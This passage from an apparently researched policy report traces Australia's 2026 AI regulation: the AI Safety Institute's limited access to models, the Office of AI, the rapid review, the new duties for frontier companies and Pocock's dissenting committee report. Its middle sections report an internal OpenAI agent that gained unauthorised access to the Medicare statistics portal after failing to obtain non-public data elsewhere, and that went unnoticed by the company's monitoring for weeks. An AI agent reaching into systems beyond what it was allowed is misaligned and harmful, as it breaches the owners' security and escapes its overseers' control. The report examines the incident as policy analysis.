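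Kate Chaney, an independent member of the lower house, had made a similar complaint in April, in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. She argued that companies gave Britain's institute early access to new models because its budget was much larger. The British had been able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model that she considered a major threat to cybersecurity, and Australia had not. Her explanation is plausible, because an institute that cannot demand access has to offer companies useful tests, which require skilled staff and good equipment. More money would therefore improve Australia's chances of seeing a model before its release, but a company could still refuse.

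## The return to binding rules in 2026 and Pocock's dissenting report

Six weeks after Pocock questioned Ayres about the AI Safety Institute, the government began planning binding rules again. On 15 July 2026 it set up an Office of AI inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office would "design and legislate" an Australian standard for AI and "unlock AI training in Australia", meaning it would get companies to train their models there. The mandatory requirements would cover large data centres, including their energy and water use, alongside strong copyright protections for creators.

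These plans were firmer than the government's March expectations for data centres, which were only guidance, but they dealt mainly with buildings. A limit on water use, for example, applies to a data centre whether or not it is used to train AI, and does not apply to a model trained overseas. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, an August briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz, noted that Albanese had not said whom the standards would bind. They thought AI companies and data centre developers were likely, and expected a bill early in 2027. They also noted that the government had ruled out a single economy-wide AI framework. The consultation that followed in September, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), was again about AI training and large data centres.

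Six ministers separately published a list of five AI safety priorities. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promised to legislate only one of them, the digital duty of care, which the government had also promised in its reply to the Senate. On the rest, the ministers would:

- consult on further privacy reform;
- pursue safety at work through a forum with employers and unions;
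- examine consumer law on matters such as AI agents that shop on a person's behalf;
- develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

The duty of care might apply to a frontier company's chatbot, but none of the priorities is specific to frontier models. The ministers mentioned these models only to report that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing them.

### The Medicare breach

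In September the government learned of an incident that neither the standards nor the priorities clearly covered. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for statistics on the public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency.

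OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

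Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. A duty to notify the government would have shortened only about the last four, because OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents had not found the breach before then. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email, so a notification law would also need to name an office that reads notifications promptly.

The agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that these included parts of internal program files and settings, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Albanese said the agent obtained no personal details, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). These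 statements are consistent with each other, but outsiders cannot check them because the government has not published its own findings.

The breach is weaker evidence for the 2024 guardrails than for the argument Pocock drew from the technology companies' testimony that year, that disclosure should not depend on their goodwill. The guardrails' heaviest duties applied before a developer put a model on the market, whereas this agent was internal, and the draft contained no duty to report incidents to a regulator. OpenAI did disclose the incident, but about four weeks after documenting it and through a public inbox.

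### The rapid review

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. PM&C ran it with the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute, two cybersecurity bodies and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia was therefore helping to review a breach of its own portal, which is a good reason to publish the full report. On 10 November Albanese released and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but he withheld the full report and suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but the public can't check that without the report.

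One of the 18 recommendations the government accepted commits it only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports would cover cyber incidents involving agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review does not itself create a duty to report.

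Another recommendation is for agencies to consider reforming the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when software does something nobody asked for. The new offence would depend on the company's precautions instead. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

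### The duties for frontier companies

On the same day, Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a new regulator to enforce them. The announcement went well beyond the July plans. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the duties as the government's response to the Medicare breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also placed them in the context of wider unease about hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The breach probably explains why the government turned to model safety, but the government had already decided in July to legislate AI standards, which would include the new duties.

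The announcement went further on incident reporting than the review, which had only recommended that the government consider a rule. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to notify the government of incidents quickly. The table compares the six duties with the 2024 guardrails.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Nearest guardrail of 2024 | Questions for the bill |
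|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls through development and deployment | 3, on security and data | Which controls are enough? |
| Assess and manage serious risks from the model | 2, on identifying and reducing risks | Which risks count as serious? |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | None | What is an incident, and how many hours or days does "rapidly" allow? |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | 10, on conformity assessment | Does evaluation come before release, and what follows a bad result? |
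| Publish a safety and security framework | 1, on a published accountability process | Can the regulator penalise a company that ignores its own framework? |
| Comply with updated standards as the technology changes | None | Who writes the updates, and how often? |

Security controls during development matter most for a case like the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running the agent internally and rules that applied only from release would not have covered it.

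The AI Safety Institute can now only ask for access to a model, a gap that Pocock and Chaney had been unable to close by arguing for a bigger budget. The duty to allow evaluation would close it. Under the new law the institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age, and the regulator could penalise a company that refused. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do this work. "Where are those people in the plan?" said its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The question is fair, because the government set the institute's budget before giving it this job.

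Evaluations are also of limited use if companies don't have to act on the results. None of the six duties, as reported, expressly requires a company to hold back a model that performs badly, and neither did the 2024 proposal. The duty to manage serious risks, one of the six, might have that effect, depending on how officials draft it.

The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. This is too vague for a statute because it does not settle whether the fifth-best developer counts, or whether a company loses its duties when rivals overtake it, even though its model is no less dangerous. In 2024 the department asked about a threshold of computing power, and a bill would need some test of that kind. The bill would also have to deal with foreign developers that publish models for anyone to download and have no business in Australia.

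EconoTimes reported that the government had set no penalty amounts, published no estimate of compliance costs and given no date for introducing the bill. The government promised to consult further before introducing it. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027, which fits Webb and colleagues' earlier forecast for the July standards.

The plan is much narrower than the ten guardrails. Like California's law, it largely avoids the duplication that the Productivity Commission feared. But a recruitment firm that builds a frontier model into a hiring tool would have no new obligations to applicants, and anyone the tool wrongly rejected would still have to rely on existing law. The government has returned to binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models and left the rest of its 2025 policy in place.

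### The joint committee

Meanwhile, Parliament was holding its own inquiry through the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses set up on 20 August 2026. The Coalition had proposed the committee, and Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's support for it. Two years earlier, the Coalition's senators had accepted a dedicated AI act only as a last resort. Its spokesmen now described AI as a moral, strategic and economic challenge that needed a national response.

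The committee had to cover subjects ranging from national security to copyright by 30 November, and it closed submissions on 14 September. A petitioner on the campaign group GetUp's site complained that this gave the public 16 working days to make submissions, and suspected that the two major parties had already settled the findings. According to the petitioner, Kate Chaney was then the only independent member.

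Pocock raised a similar suspicion in October, this time with more evidence. On 13 October the committee sent Albanese early advice in an open letter of more than six pages. It urged him to ensure that Australian creators were paid for their work and kept control of it, to invest in critical AI infrastructure, and to increase oversight of government systems. Pocock said the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the marked-up copy, on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

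Jo Briskey, the committee's Labor chair, and Jonno Duniam, its Liberal co-chair, insisted that it was working independently. The markups show that an adviser commented on the draft, but not that any recommendation changed as a result. It is still odd for a committee to let the recipient's staff edit its advice, and Pocock had reason to object whether or not the edits mattered.

By 24 November the committee had delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. It backed an AI safety regulator, noting that Albanese had already announced one, and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also wanted companies to pay creators whose work they use for training, with penalties for those that do not. The committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia,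 according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Its conditions included national standards for energy and water use, computing capacity reserved for domestic users, and requirements for companies that train advanced models in the country.

### Pocock's dissent

Pocock answered with a 69-page dissenting report. In it he presented evidence for "more stringent safeguards" in law, according to the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia. The specific demands the newspaper describes concern data centres and copyright, not testing frontier models or controlling their release.

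His main proposal on data centres was a 5 per cent levy on their revenue. He had floated it in October, when he said it could raise $500 million, about what Australia spends each year on social and affordable housing through its housing fund, according to The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'*. He also wanted to pause all new data centre approvals until strict rules were in force. Those rules would ban gas as a primary power source, limit diesel backup generators, require genuinely additional renewable energy and guarantee consultation with local communities.

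Pocock also wanted the rules to cover data centres already operating or under construction, and here his dissent addressed a real weakness in the government's plan. The Point, citing the ABC, reported that the planned standards would miss some of the largest centres because ministers did not expect to apply them retrospectively.

Pocock still wanted to protect creators' rights, but he no longer sought the urgent bill to strengthen copyright law that he had called for in 2024. He now asked the government to leave the law unchanged, enforce it and help creators and companies strike licensing deals. He argued that any change should require the consent of most rights holders, full public consultation and an analysis of its effects abroad. A new bill was now more likely to weaken creators' rights than to strengthen them. Jacqui Lambie, a senator from Tasmania, told parliament she had heard that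 technology companies were offering data centres in return for changes to copyright law.

Pocock accused Labor and the Coalition of "selling our creatives out", even though the committee report recommends payment and penalties. The disagreement may be about consent. Pocock wanted authors to keep the right to refuse, which a scheme can take away even if it guarantees payment.

### The charge against the major parties

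Pocock's broadest criticism was that "the major parties are not taking the risks of AI seriously" and were too interested in vague benefits. He said that the committee's recommendations did not address some of the public's main concerns and were too weak on others. His comments in the newspaper do not mention the duties that Albanese had announced two weeks before the committee reported.

Those duties make the charge too sweeping, because a government that planned to ignore the risks would not have promised to penalise OpenAI or Google for refusing an independent evaluation. The duties also go further on frontier AI than Pocock's 2024 recommendations, which proposed a safety centre without the power to demand access to a model. The committee addressed safety too, by supporting the regulator and seeking conditions on frontier training.

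Pocock's case is stronger on timing. The government abandoned its 2024 guardrails and was still relying on existing laws in April 2026. It announced duties for frontier companies only after one of their agents broke into a government website, and by the end of November it still had no bill. The committee's support for a regulator is not strong evidence of urgency, because the prime minister had already committed to one.

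Pocock could also point out that both major parties supported frontier training in Australia while the safety rules for the companies concerned were still only a list of headings. A company that has already spent billions of dollars on a data centre has more leverage over the drafting of those rules than one still waiting for approval, so a pause would preserve the government's bargaining position. This is a better argument for a pause than the pressure on power and water supplies, because standards could manage that pressure without a pause.

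But a pause on Australian data centres would do little for frontier safety by itself, because companies would keep training their models overseas and Australians would keep using them. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and no Australian planning decision would have stopped it. The duties announced in November could constrain such a company wherever it trains its models, if parliament passes them and the regulator can enforce them abroad.
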